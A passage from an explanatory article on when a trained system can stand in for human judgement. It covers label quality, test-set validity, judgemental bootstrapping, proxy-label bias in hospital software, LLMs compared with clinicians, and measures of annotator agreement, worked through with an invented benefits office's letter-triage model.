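# Can a trained system stand in for human judgement? Checking the data behind it and the competence it appears to have

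## What it means to trust a trained system in place of a human judge

A trained system is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Organisations use such systems for work that used to need a person's judgement, such as sorting letters, reading medical scans, grading exam answers and rating the output of other AI systems. Psychologists were already building simple formulas to imitate expert judges decades ago. Whether anyone should rely on a trained system depends largely on its examples, particularly who judged them, how well they were judged, and how closely they resemble the cases the system will handle.

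A hypothetical public office receives 100,000 letters a year. A few are urgent, such as one from a tenant who faces eviction on Friday or from a family with no money for food because a payment failed. Caseworkers have always picked these out by reading. The office now wants a model to mark the urgent letters, and has trained it on 20,000 past letters, each labelled with a caseworker's decision.

The office is made up, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, runs two similar systems and has published a record of each. *Urgent Journal Messages* (DWP, October 2025) describes a model that checks around 2 million online messages a month for signs that the sender may come to harm. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* (DWP, November 2025) describes a system that reads about 25,000 scanned letters and documents a day and lists people who may need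 urgent help. In both cases, staff still decide what to do.

### How a system learns from labels

A label is the answer attached to an example in a dataset, and an annotator is a person who gives labels. In the invented office, the labels are "urgent" and "not urgent", and the caseworkers are the annotators, although they didn't think of themselves that way.

DWP's message model is a logistic regression, simple enough to follow by hand. It searches each message for certain words and phrases, each of which has a weight, and turns the weights it finds into a probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the model flags the message. Suppose the office's model works the same way, with every letter starting from a score of −3, "eviction" adding 2 and "tomorrow" adding 1.5. A letter with both words scores 0.5. The formula 1/(1 + e^−score) converts that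 to a probability of 0.62, so with a threshold of 0.5 the model flags the letter. A letter with only "eviction" has a probability of 0.27 and gets no flag.

Training sets these weights. It starts with arbitrary values, runs the model on a labelled letter and compares the result with the label. If the caseworker marked the 0.62 letter "not urgent", the model was 0.62 too high, and the training program lowers the weights of both words slightly, in proportion to the gap. If the caseworker marked it "urgent", the model was 0.38 too low, and the program raises the weights. After many passes through the 20,000 letters, the increases and decreases roughly balance and the weights settle. Large neural networks have millions or billions of weights and pick up far subtler patterns, but when they learn from labels, training corrects their weights in the same sort of way. The corrections depend on what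 the caseworkers decided, not on how urgent the letters actually were.

### Why people trust a test score

A system with enough weights can store the answers to its training examples, so a high score on those examples proves little. Developers therefore usually keep some labelled cases out of training (the test data) and score the system on them. DWP had 53,635 messages that staff had flagged as urgent and a random sample of 5,354,268 others. It trained its system on 80% of these and tested it on the remaining 20%.

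The reason for trusting the score is the same as for trusting an opinion poll. If the test letters are a fair sample of the letters the office will receive, and nobody has tuned the model to them, then its error rate on the test estimates its error rate in service. Both conditions are easy to break. The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes a 1973 warning about researchers who designed and tested a classifier on the same small sample. The warning also describes a less obvious mistake, in which researchers repeatedly refined the classifier after looking at the same test results, which in effect turns the test into training data.

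DWP's letter scanner shows how little a test can establish. Before launch, its developers tried it on at least 15 synthetic documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters, and they used the same material to adjust its thresholds. DWP reports that the scanner made no errors on this test set. But a system that gets 15 out of 15 right could still have a true error rate of up to 18% (the 95% upper confidence bound), even if the synthetic documents were just like real post and nobody had tuned the system on them. Once the scanner was in live use, the developers reviewed its outputs by hand every day. This is better evidence, but checking a daily list of flagged letters catches false alarms much more readily than letters the scanner missed.

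*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes shared public tests, or benchmarks, as the dominant way of evaluating machine learning models. Current methods reach about 99.87% on MNIST, a well-known benchmark of handwritten digits, but such a score may not hold on other data. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two famous image benchmarks, following the original procedure as closely as they could, every model did worse, though the order of the models hardly changed. *Datasets* puts the drop at about five years of progress. In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt concludes that rankings carry over from one dataset to another surprisingly well, but accuracy figures do not. He adds that even rankings have become less reliable for models trained on the internet, because outsiders don't know how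 much test-like material a model has already seen. A supplier's benchmark score may therefore help the office choose between two products, but the office can't use it to predict how many of its own letters the chosen product will get wrong.

### Garbage in, garbage out

People who distrust trained systems usually cite the computing proverb "garbage in, garbage out". The idea is older than the phrase. In his 1864 memoir, Charles Babbage, the English designer of mechanical calculating engines, recalled that two members of Parliament had asked him whether the right answers would come out if the wrong figures were put in. He wrote that he could not grasp "the kind of confusion of ideas that could provoke such a question".

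The phrase "garbage in, garbage out" was in print by 10 November 1957, when *The Hammond Times*, an Indiana newspaper, published an article on the mathematicians who ran the US Army's computers. Word Histories' *‘garbage in, garbage out’* (2022) reproduces the article. One of the mathematicians, Specialist William Mellin, explains that if the programmer makes mistakes, the machine will too, because "It can’t think for itself." Mellin was talking about bad programs, but by 1961 a Virginia newspaper was applying the phrase to bad data, which is how most people use it now.

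Many accounts credit the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" to George Fuechsel, who taught IBM's customers to use its 305 RAMAC computer. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces how he came to be credited. In 2004 Fuechsel wrote in a blog comment that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959 and had believed ever since that he coined it, but he also asked, "Did I?" In 2007 an anonymous editor added the claim to Wikipedia without mentioning his doubt. A book repeated the claim about three years later, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited that book as its source. At least five books now tell the story. The 1957 article predates Fuechsel's course, and Mellin didn't claim the phrase either, so its inventor remains unknown.

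Five books that copy one another are worth about as much as one book. Much the same goes for labels.

### What learning does to the proverb

A calculator given a wrong figure will carry the error into its answer. A learning system averages over thousands of labels, so one wrong label may have little effect, but if many labels share the same error, the system may learn it as a rule. Babbage thought politicians were muddled when they asked whether his machine could produce right answers from wrong figures, but the question is sensible for a trained system, which sometimes can.

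How much errors matter depends on their kind. A random error is a wrong label or verdict that does not depend on the features of the case. For example, a caseworker may accidentally tick the wrong box, which is equally likely on any letter. Suppose this happens to one label in twenty, and 80% of letters mentioning eviction are truly urgent. Then about 77% of those letters will be labelled urgent, and the model will still learn that eviction matters. *Can VLM Pseudo-Labels Train a Time-Series QA Model That Outperforms the VLM?* (2025), a paper about training one model on another's labels, gives the standard explanation that in each batch of examples, the corrections from random wrong labels tend to cancel, while those from right labels reinforce each other.

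A model can be accurate despite some wrong labels, but only up to a point. In *Why Can Accurate Models Be Learned from Inaccurate Annotations?*, Si, Cui and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped labels in a collection of small images in 100 categories. With flip probabilities of up to 10%, the trained model was nearly as accurate as one trained on clean labels, but past a certain level of noise, accuracy fell. Real labelling mistakes seldom follow such a simple pattern, and they can affect some people more than others. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied predictions about patients and found that models that do well overall can still subject individuals to what they call a "lottery of mistakes".

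A systematic error depends on features of the case, so a system can learn it. If the office's caseworkers are short of time and read only the first page of long letters, they will label a long letter "not urgent" whenever the bad news comes on page two. The model will learn to rate long letters as less urgent, and another 20,000 letters labelled in the same way would only reinforce the pattern. Testing won't reveal the error, because the same caseworkers labelled the test letters with the same habit, so a model that has copied the habit scores better than one that hasn't.

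In Blundell and Hart's *4.0496 Words* (1990), a digest of messages from an email discussion list, Michael Hart proposed the phrase "garbage in, gospel out" to describe a kind of trust in computers. People prepare the input carelessly, but everyone assumes the output is correct because a computer produced it.

### Three questions that a test score runs together

Trust in the model depends on the answers to three questions, although the claim by the office's supplier that it "gets 89% right" sounds like an answer to just one.

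Agreement is how often two judges, human or machine, give the same answer. Testing a system against caseworkers' labels measures only how often it agrees with the caseworkers.

Whether the human judges are right is a question of validity, meaning how well a judgement or score tracks what it is meant to measure. DWP discloses that the staff whose flags served as labels checked only messages containing particular key words, so urgent messages without those words may be labelled non-urgent in the data. DWP reports that the model's recall, the share of urgent messages it catches, was 79.7% in 2024. If that figure was also measured against staff flags, as in the original test data, it leaves out any urgent messages the key words missed. If the model had flagged one of those missed messages in testing, the test would have counted it as a mistake.

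Both also need to hold on new cases. The US standards institute NIST once issued handwriting data in which the training digits came from two thousand Census Bureau employees and the test digits from five hundred high school students. *Datasets* recounts that the researchers who made MNIST from this data mixed the two groups before splitting them again. This gave a fair test of one mixed population, but the test could no longer show how well a system trained on employees' handwriting reads students' handwriting, which is closer to what a buyer needs to know. The invented office would learn more by testing on its most recent months of letters than on a random draw from all its past ones. Even then, a change in the law can make the system unreliable. If the deadline for an appeal drops from a month to a week, letters that could safely wait last year are urgent this year, and the caseworkers'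 old labels, though correct when given, would train the system to misjudge such letters.

### Counting the two kinds of mistake

The supplier's 89% figure has another limitation. Suppose the office keeps a further 1,000 letters out of training and, for now, that everyone knows which are truly urgent. The model flags 80 of the 100 urgent letters and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900.

| | Urgent | Not urgent | Total |
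|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the letter | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Model does not flag it | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 890 letters correctly, which gives the 89% figure, but a model that never flagged anything would classify 900 correctly. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide whenever the important cases are rare.

Sensitivity is the share of true positives that the judge calls positive, here 80 out of 100, or 0.8. (Recall is another name for it.) Specificity is the share of true negatives that the judge calls negative, here 810 out of 900, or 0.9. Youden's J, which takes its name from the statistician W. J. Youden, who proposed it in 1950, adds the two and subtracts 1:

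J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7

A perfect judge has a J of 1. The model that flags nothing has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, so its J is 0. A model that flags 30% of letters at random also has a J of 0 (0.3 + 0.7 − 1). A negative J means the judge does worse than guessing.

The share of flags that are right depends on how rare urgent cases are, although J does not. In the invented office, 80 of the 170 flags are right, or 47%. DWP reports that only 15.3% of its model's flags are right, but only about 1% of the messages in its development data were urgent. If the same held in 2024, the published figures imply a specificity of about 0.96 and a J of about 0.75, slightly better than the invented model's. Most of the false alarms are due to the large number of ordinary messages.

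J also doesn't settle where the threshold should be. Lowering it catches more urgent letters but causes more false alarms. J gives equal weight to a change of 0.1 in sensitivity and a change of 0.1 in specificity, although in this batch the first is 10 urgent letters and the second is 90 ordinary ones. Over a year of 100,000 letters in the same proportions, the model would miss 2,000 urgent letters and send 9,000 ordinary ones to the front of the queue. Somebody at the office has to decide whether that is tolerable.

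These calculations assumed that everyone knew which letters were urgent. In practice the office has only its caseworkers' judgements, so it first needs to decide what the model should match. Then it should find out how good the human labels are and how wrong or missing data has affected the model. Next it should audit the dataset and the test, and check that the model gets its right answers by using the skill the job needs. Finally, it can compare the model with its caseworkers and use a small set of fresh human labels to correct for the remaining errors.

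## Choosing what the system should match: people's judgements or real outcomes

In the early twentieth century, American corn experts examined ears of corn each spring to predict the size of the crop. In 1917 Hughes had experts rate 500 ears and found that they largely agreed. Hughes then built a formula that imitated a typical expert. Its results matched the experts' ratings closely but correlated only weakly with the actual yield. The formula also showed that the experts put too much weight on the length of the ear. Henry Wallace drew on the study in a 1923 article about how corn judges think.

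Armstrong notes in *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (2001) that Hughes did not report how well the experts' ratings predicted the yield. The ratings are unlikely to have predicted it much better than a formula that matched them so closely. Love and Wentz, in *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn* (1917), found that length, weight and most other visible features of a seed ear were too weakly related to yield to help anyone choose seed. Only the ear's circumference was significantly related to yield.

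The experts agreed with each other about corn and the formula reproduced their judgements, but that agreement didn't make the judgements correct. If the invented office trains its model on caseworkers' decisions, the model could likewise match decisions that are wrong. The office could instead train it on outcomes, such as whether the sender lost their home or ran out of food in the weeks after writing. It should make this choice first, because every later check compares the system with whatever it has chosen.

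### Replacing an expert with an equation

What Hughes did now has a name, judgemental bootstrapping. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.) Suppose the office tried it on one caseworker. The caseworker rates 200 letters for urgency from 0 to 10. For each letter, a clerk records a few cues, meaning pieces of information the caseworker might use. Here there are three, each scored 1 for yes and 0 for no: a deadline within a week, no money left, and children in the household. Linear regression then finds the weights that bring the predicted ratings as close as possible to the caseworker's own, by making the sum of the squared gaps as small as it can. The result might be:

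rating = 1 + 4 × deadline + 3 × no money + 1 × children

A letter from a family with no money and no deadline scores 1 + 3 + 1 = 5. From now on the office uses the equation instead of the caseworker.

The office actually plans to train a model on 20,000 past decisions, which is the same method with yes-or-no labels and many more cues. Armstrong recommends using more than 100 cases when the cases are real, and including cues that experts may not know they use. For example, an interviewer who means to judge job skills may respond to height, looks or accent.

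### The evidence that the copy can beat the original

Psychologists came to this method through an older dispute about "clinical" and "statistical" prediction. In clinical prediction a person weighs the information in their head, while in statistical prediction a formula combines it, usually with weights fitted to past outcomes. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies in a 1954 book and concluded in favour of the formulas. Robyn Dawes reported in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that he could find no study in which clinical judgement had beaten a formula when both used the same codable information. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) describes a later review of 136 medical and psychological studies, which found that formulas were typically at least as accurate as people, though people sometimes did better.

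Those formulas had the advantage of learning from outcomes. Goldberg, in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970), asked whether a formula could beat an expert after learning only from that expert. He used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated how likely 861 psychiatric patients were to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on 11 personality-test scores per patient. Goldberg fitted an equation to each psychologist's ratings, then compared both the psychologist and the equation with the patients' actual diagnoses. The equation was more accurate for 25 of the 29 psychologists (Dawes gives the number as 26). The result held when Goldberg built the equations on half of the patients and tested them on the other half, where they were again more accurate 86% of the time.

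The margins were small, however. The table shows average validities from Dawes's summary of five studies. Validity here is the correlation with the outcome, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no relation. The third column shows results for a model that weights every cue equally, and the last shows results for a model with weights fitted to outcomes and tested on new cases.

| Task | Judge | Equation copied from judge | Equal weights | Equation fitted to outcomes |
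|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Artificial task with ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | – |

The fourth row comes from Dawes's own department, where he tried to predict how the faculty would later rate 111 graduate students, using a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of their previous college. On new cases, the predictions of an equation fitted to outcomes correlated 0.38 with the later ratings, against 0.19 for the admissions committee. Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to calculate the committee's figure, because the committee had changed its rating scale from year to year. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of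 0.19 among 23 people runs from about −0.24 to 0.56. On this evidence alone, the committee could have been as good as the formula, although the result is often presented as proof that a formula is twice as good.

The equal-weights column shows that, in all five studies, adding up the cues with equal weights beat the equation copied from the judge, provided the cues were on a common scale and pointed in the right direction. Even random weights did about as well as the copied ones on average. These results are evidence against the idea that the equation succeeds by capturing an expert's wisdom. Dawes's explanation is that moderate changes in the weights hardly alter the ranking. If two cues are unrelated, a score that counts the first double still correlates at 0.80 with one that counts the second double. He concludes that people are good at choosing cues and knowing which way they point, but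 bad at combining them.

Dawes knew of one published exception. Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict from five financial ratios which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right on average and their equations 72%, and 77% of the officers beat their own equation. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values that can distort a linear equation. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the equations, 72% of the equations beat their officers. Dawes adds that the ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

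Armstrong counted eleven published comparisons. The copied equation was more accurate in eight, equally accurate in two and less accurate in one. That is a good record, but the studies vary widely in strength. One of the eight favourable results rests on 19 students, and in five of the eleven studies the researchers tested the equations on the same cases they had used to build them. Kaufmann and Wittmann's larger meta-analysis also favours the equations, especially when accuracy was measured against an objective outcome. Most of the individual differences they list are below 0.1 in either direction, which fits Camerer's conclusion in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981) that the method improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

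### Where the improvement comes from

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". A bored, tired or distracted clinician may judge the same case differently on Monday and Friday. An equation applies the expert's usual weights without this variation, so it gives the same answer every time.

The lens model equation puts numbers on this. The name comes from the idea that a judge sees the outcome only through cues, as if through a lens. Imagine fitting two linear formulas to the same cues, one to predict the outcome and one to predict the judge's ratings. Then:

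r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- r is the judge's validity, the correlation between the ratings and the outcome.
- Rₑ is how well the first formula predicts the outcome.
- Rₛ is how well the second formula predicts the judge's ratings. It is lower if the judge is inconsistent, or uses the cues in ways a linear formula can't express.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is high if the judge's weights work much like the right ones.
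- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the formulas miss.

Goldberg's averages were G = 0.68, Rₑ = 0.46, Rₛ = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The first part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24. The second part is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. Together they give 0.29, close to the clinicians' actual average of 0.28. (Multiplying averages doesn't give exactly the average of the products.)

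The copied equation is perfectly predictable from the cues, so its Rₛ is 1 and the second part disappears. Its validity is G × Rₑ = 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31. The equation gains 0.07 from consistency and loses 0.05 because it leaves out any knowledge of the clinicians' that doesn't fit a linear formula. If the clinicians had more such knowledge, the copy would do worse than they did.

An equation fitted to the outcomes also corrects the weights, so its G is 1 and its validity can reach 0.46. In this example, copying the judges adds about 0.03 to their validity, and learning from outcomes adds another 0.15.

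Averaging several judges also removes inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the average had a validity of 0.35, better than the typical copied equation and slightly better than an equation copied from the average (0.33). But this requires every judge to read every case. The office's labels come from many caseworkers who each read different letters, and a model trained on all the labels blends the caseworkers' habits. It may therefore do better than a typical caseworker, even though each letter needs only one reader.

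### What copying preserves

A system trained to match a person's judgements keeps any mistake that person makes consistently. Armstrong describes a study in which 15 psychiatrists predicted which of 40 patients would become violent in the week after admission. The psychiatrists treated suspiciousness as a warning sign. It had a correlation of 0.49 with their predictions but −0.03 with actual assaults. Forty patients are too few to rule out a weak link, but a link as strong as the psychiatrists assumed is very unlikely. An equation fitted to their predictions would give suspiciousness the same undeserved weight for every patient, even when a psychiatrist would have overlooked it.

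Equations copied from people's judgements predicted less well than the people themselves in only one comparison, in which 116 interviewers had rated 26,197 Israeli conscripts for their chance of success. The equations' predictions correlated at 0.216 with the soldiers' later disciplinary records, against 0.230 for the interviewers' ratings. Armstrong points out that the interviewers gave higher ratings to independent-minded men, and there is little reason to expect such men to get into less trouble. He says elsewhere that journal reviewers are biased against surprising findings, so researchers with such findings are better off if reviewers are unreliable.

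Sometimes an expert's overall judgement is not worth copying, even though the expert has observed features that predict the outcome. In a study by Einhorn, expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They recorded a set of features for each biopsy and then rated the overall severity of the disease. All the patients later died, so Einhorn could compare the ratings with how long each had lived. The ratings had almost exactly zero correlation with survival time. In Kaufmann and Wittmann's list, equations fitted to the doctors' severity ratings did no better than the doctors (the difference was −0.01). But when Einhorn fitted an equation to survival time, using the features the same doctors had recorded, it did predict survival.

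### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

The office can train only on what a database records, and "being in serious trouble" isn't recorded. It may train on a proxy label, which is a recorded quantity that stands in for what the office wants to know.

The best-known example comes from American hospitals, which run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs and use commercial software to choose the patients. The software that Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019) was trained to predict how much each patient would cost the following year. Cost seems a fair stand-in for need, since sicker people usually cost more to treat.

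The researchers obtained the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015, along with their bills, diagnoses and laboratory results. Patients in the top 3% of scores qualified for the programme automatically, and doctors considered the others above the 55th percentile. At the cut-off for automatic entry, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Counts of diagnoses are also a proxy, since people who seldom see a doctor may collect fewer of them, but blood pressure, blood sugar and other measurements also indicated that the Black patients were in worse health.

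The software didn't use race as an input, and it predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The researchers suggest several possible reasons, including practical barriers to getting care, discrimination and lower trust in doctors. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, accurate cost predictions understated Black patients' need, and testing the software on cost would not have revealed the problem.

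To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, using the same method and inputs for each. When the model predicted total cost, Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of scores. Their share was 21.0% when the model predicted avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The chronic-conditions model was worse than the total-cost model at finding expensive patients, as its top 3% accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5%. But its top 3% also accounted for 14.8% of all active chronic conditions, compared with 10.5% for the total-cost model.

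In a separate simulation using the original scores, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally sick near the cut-off. Black patients' share of automatic places rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The office's staff make the final decision, but they may not notice such a problem. In the hospital, doctors corrected very little of it. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked the same number of patients from each band of scores at random, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest in each band, according to the model of chronic conditions.

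The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. They changed only what the software had to predict, keeping the same data, inputs and training method, and this reduced the excess illness among Black patients at the same score by 84%.

The office could easily make the same mistake with complaints. Suppose it labels a letter urgent if the sender complained again within a month. A confident sender with a minor problem may complain again, while a tenant who has lost their home may not.

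### Language models scored against outcomes

A large language model can rate a letter without training on the office's labels, but the office still has to decide whether to score the model's ratings against people's judgements or real outcomes. Recent medical studies show how much this choice matters.

In the best comparison with outcomes, Liu and colleagues followed seriously ill patients on high-flow oxygen and asked GPT-4 and doctors to predict who would need a breathing tube within 48 hours. According to the review *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* (2025), GPT-4 scored 0.82, about the same as specialists, while non-specialists scored 0.66. The score is the chance of ranking a random patient who got a tube as higher risk than a random patient who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are much stronger, so 0.82 is a poor guide to how they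 would score. This outcome also depends partly on judgement, because a doctor decides when to put the tube in.

Other studies test systems against real outcomes but don't compare them with doctors. *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* (2025) covers a study in which GPT-4 predicted survival after cardiac arrest about as well as standard clinical scores (0.85 against 0.83). In another study, a newer version of GPT-4 predicted deaths fairly well from medical notes but predicted the length of intensive care stays no better than a trivial baseline. The reviewers would have liked a comparison with doctors in that study too. *Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) compares language models with a model trained on deaths among intensive care patients with bleeding in the brain. The language models separated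 survivors from non-survivors moderately well, but their answers changed substantially with the wording of the prompt.

Many studies that compare models with doctors use other doctors' opinions as the standard. Xie, Tang and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), gave 60 cases to 16 language models and 60 physicians and had five senior experts score the anonymised answers. The leading general-purpose models scored higher than the physicians. This shows that the experts preferred those models' answers, but not that patients would have recovered faster. Experts can give high marks to answers that share their own mistakes, as the corn experts would have done with anyone who favoured long ears. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* (2026), five of eleven models equalled or beat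 the pooled score of eight clinicians at sorting written cases into risk classes. The reference was again an answer agreed by experts, and the clinicians varied widely in how well they matched it.

Even a study of predictions may measure only agreement with experts. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (2026) reviews two studies in which language models read case descriptions and predicted the long-term course of depression or schizophrenia. The predictions were comparable to those of experts, but nobody followed the patients to check whether the experts were right. The same review includes a study in which GPT-4 did about as well as expert clinicians at predicting mental health crises from telehealth data, which is closer to what the office needs.

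### Judgements, outcomes or some of each

Real outcomes are the better target where reliable data on them exist. They can show that experts believe something false, and a system trained on them can become more accurate than the people it replaces. When thirteen managers forecast a magazine's advertising sales, equations built to imitate each manager's forecasts had errors 6.4% smaller on average than the managers' own, but a model fitted to the actual sales did better still.

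Often there is no suitable outcome to match, or it arrives too late. An admissions committee may care about how a student's career turns out, but Dawes points out that it would have to wait at least 20 years after graduation to find out. Some tasks, such as grading an essay for style, have no outcome other than someone's opinion. In such cases a system that copies good judges may be the best available, and the evidence suggests it will usually be at least as accurate as a typical judge in the group. Judgements are also useful when rules change, because caseworkers can apply a new deadline the day it takes effect, while its consequences take months to appear in the records.

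Outcomes also depend on what people did about the case. If a caseworker reads the tenant's letter on Wednesday and stops Friday's eviction, the record shows no eviction, and a model trained on such records learns to associate similar letters with a low risk of eviction. People's actions can also make an earlier judgement look better than it was. Dawes notes that admissions officers feel vindicated when a student they picked does well, although the teaching may deserve much of the credit. Obermeyer and colleagues had to check that the care programme hadn't changed the health measures they used. An organisation may also have outcomes for only some of its cases, which is a separate problem.

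Einhorn's study suggests a way to use both judgements and outcomes. Caseworkers could record the facts in each letter, such as deadlines, money and children, and the office could use outcomes to decide how much each fact should count. Dawes reports that fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per cue before they beat equal weights. For ten cues, that means 150 to 200 letters, or more if the outcome is rare. The office could follow up a random 1,000 letters by telephone a month later, and perhaps 100 of them would turn out to have been urgent.

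Where the office had already helped, the caller couldn't observe what would have happened otherwise. Someone, perhaps a housing adviser with the full file, would have to judge how bad things would have become. That label is still a human judgement, but so were the diagnoses Goldberg used to score his psychologists. The people who made those diagnoses had far more information than 11 test scores.

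## Measuring how consistent and meaningful the human labels are

People supply the labels whether the office trains on caseworkers' decisions or asks a housing adviser what would have happened. Before training a system to copy those people, the office should find out whether two of them would give the same letter the same label. It can't learn this from its 20,000 past decisions, because only one caseworker read each letter. It needs to have at least two people label the same letters without seeing each other's answers.

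### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two caseworkers read the same 100 letters and each marks 10 as urgent.

| | Second caseworker: urgent | Second caseworker: not urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First caseworker: urgent | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| First caseworker: not urgent | 6 | 84 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two labellers agree on 88 of the 100 letters, but 84 of those are letters that neither marked as urgent. Of the 16 letters that at least one of them marked as urgent, they agree on only 4.

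Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, allows for the agreement that luck would produce. If each caseworker had picked 10 letters at random, the chance of both marking a given letter would be 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and the chance of both passing over it would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is therefore 0.82, and

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

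Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, so these caseworkers are a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This estimate is rough, since the 95% confidence interval from 100 letters runs from about −0.02 to 0.69. With 1,000 letters in the same proportions, the interval would run from 0.22 to 0.45.

Kappa also depends on how common urgent letters are. If half the letters are urgent, two judges who err independently, each with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, have a kappa of 0.49. If a tenth are urgent, their kappa falls to 0.31, although their sensitivity and specificity are the same. Rules of thumb for labelling a kappa "moderate" or "substantial" don't account for this, so the office should look at the full table too.

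Kappa is for two annotators who have both labelled everything. If the office has many caseworkers and only some of them label each letter, it can use Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of annotators and missing labels. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement that would result from shuffling all the labels among the letters. In the example the two disagreements are 0.12 and 0.181, so alpha is 0.34. If the labels are scores from 0 to 10, alpha can also treat a disagreement between 2 and 9 as worse than one between 8 and 9.

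### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Neither measure shows which caseworker is right. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates even when nobody knows the true answers. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the data used in the 1979 paper. Anaesthetists read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a four-point scale. One anaesthetist rated every form three times, several weeks apart.

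For the office's letters, the method would work like this:

1. Guess the probability that each letter is urgent, using the share of its readers who marked it urgent.
2. Treat those guesses as correct for now, and calculate the overall share of urgent letters and each caseworker's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to recalculate the probability that each letter is urgent, so that accurate caseworkers count for more.
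4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 3 can give a different answer from the majority vote. Suppose the current estimates are that 10% of letters are urgent, Ann has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.99, and Bob and Carol each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.9. Ann marks a letter urgent and the other two don't. The probability that a letter is urgent and gets these three labels is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0144. The probability that it is not urgent and gets the same labels is 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0073. The probability that this letter is urgent is 0.0144 / (0.0144 + 0.0073) = 0.66.

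The method works because accurate annotators tend to agree with one another, while a careless one disagrees with everybody. Two annotators are not enough because their yes-or-no labels can combine in only four ways, which gives three independent proportions for estimating five unknowns (the share of urgent letters and two error rates per person). Three annotators give seven proportions for seven unknowns. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* argues for using three observers when a definitive diagnosis is too risky or costly to obtain.

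The office must also assume that its caseworkers usually do better than guessing. Otherwise the labels would fit equally well if every "urgent" really meant "not urgent". With little data, the original procedure often estimates that an annotator never makes a particular kind of mistake, which is rarely believable. Pullin and colleagues avoid this by starting from a weak assumption that annotators are usually right.

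### When annotators make the same mistakes

Multiplying the probabilities in step 3 is valid only if one caseworker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely for a given true answer. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) calls this the model's key assumption. The assumption fails when caseworkers share a habit, such as reading only the first page of long letters, because the method then counts their shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

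Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes matter for LLM judges, which are large language models that label or grade in place of people. Nine models from seven families labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. For each pair, the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

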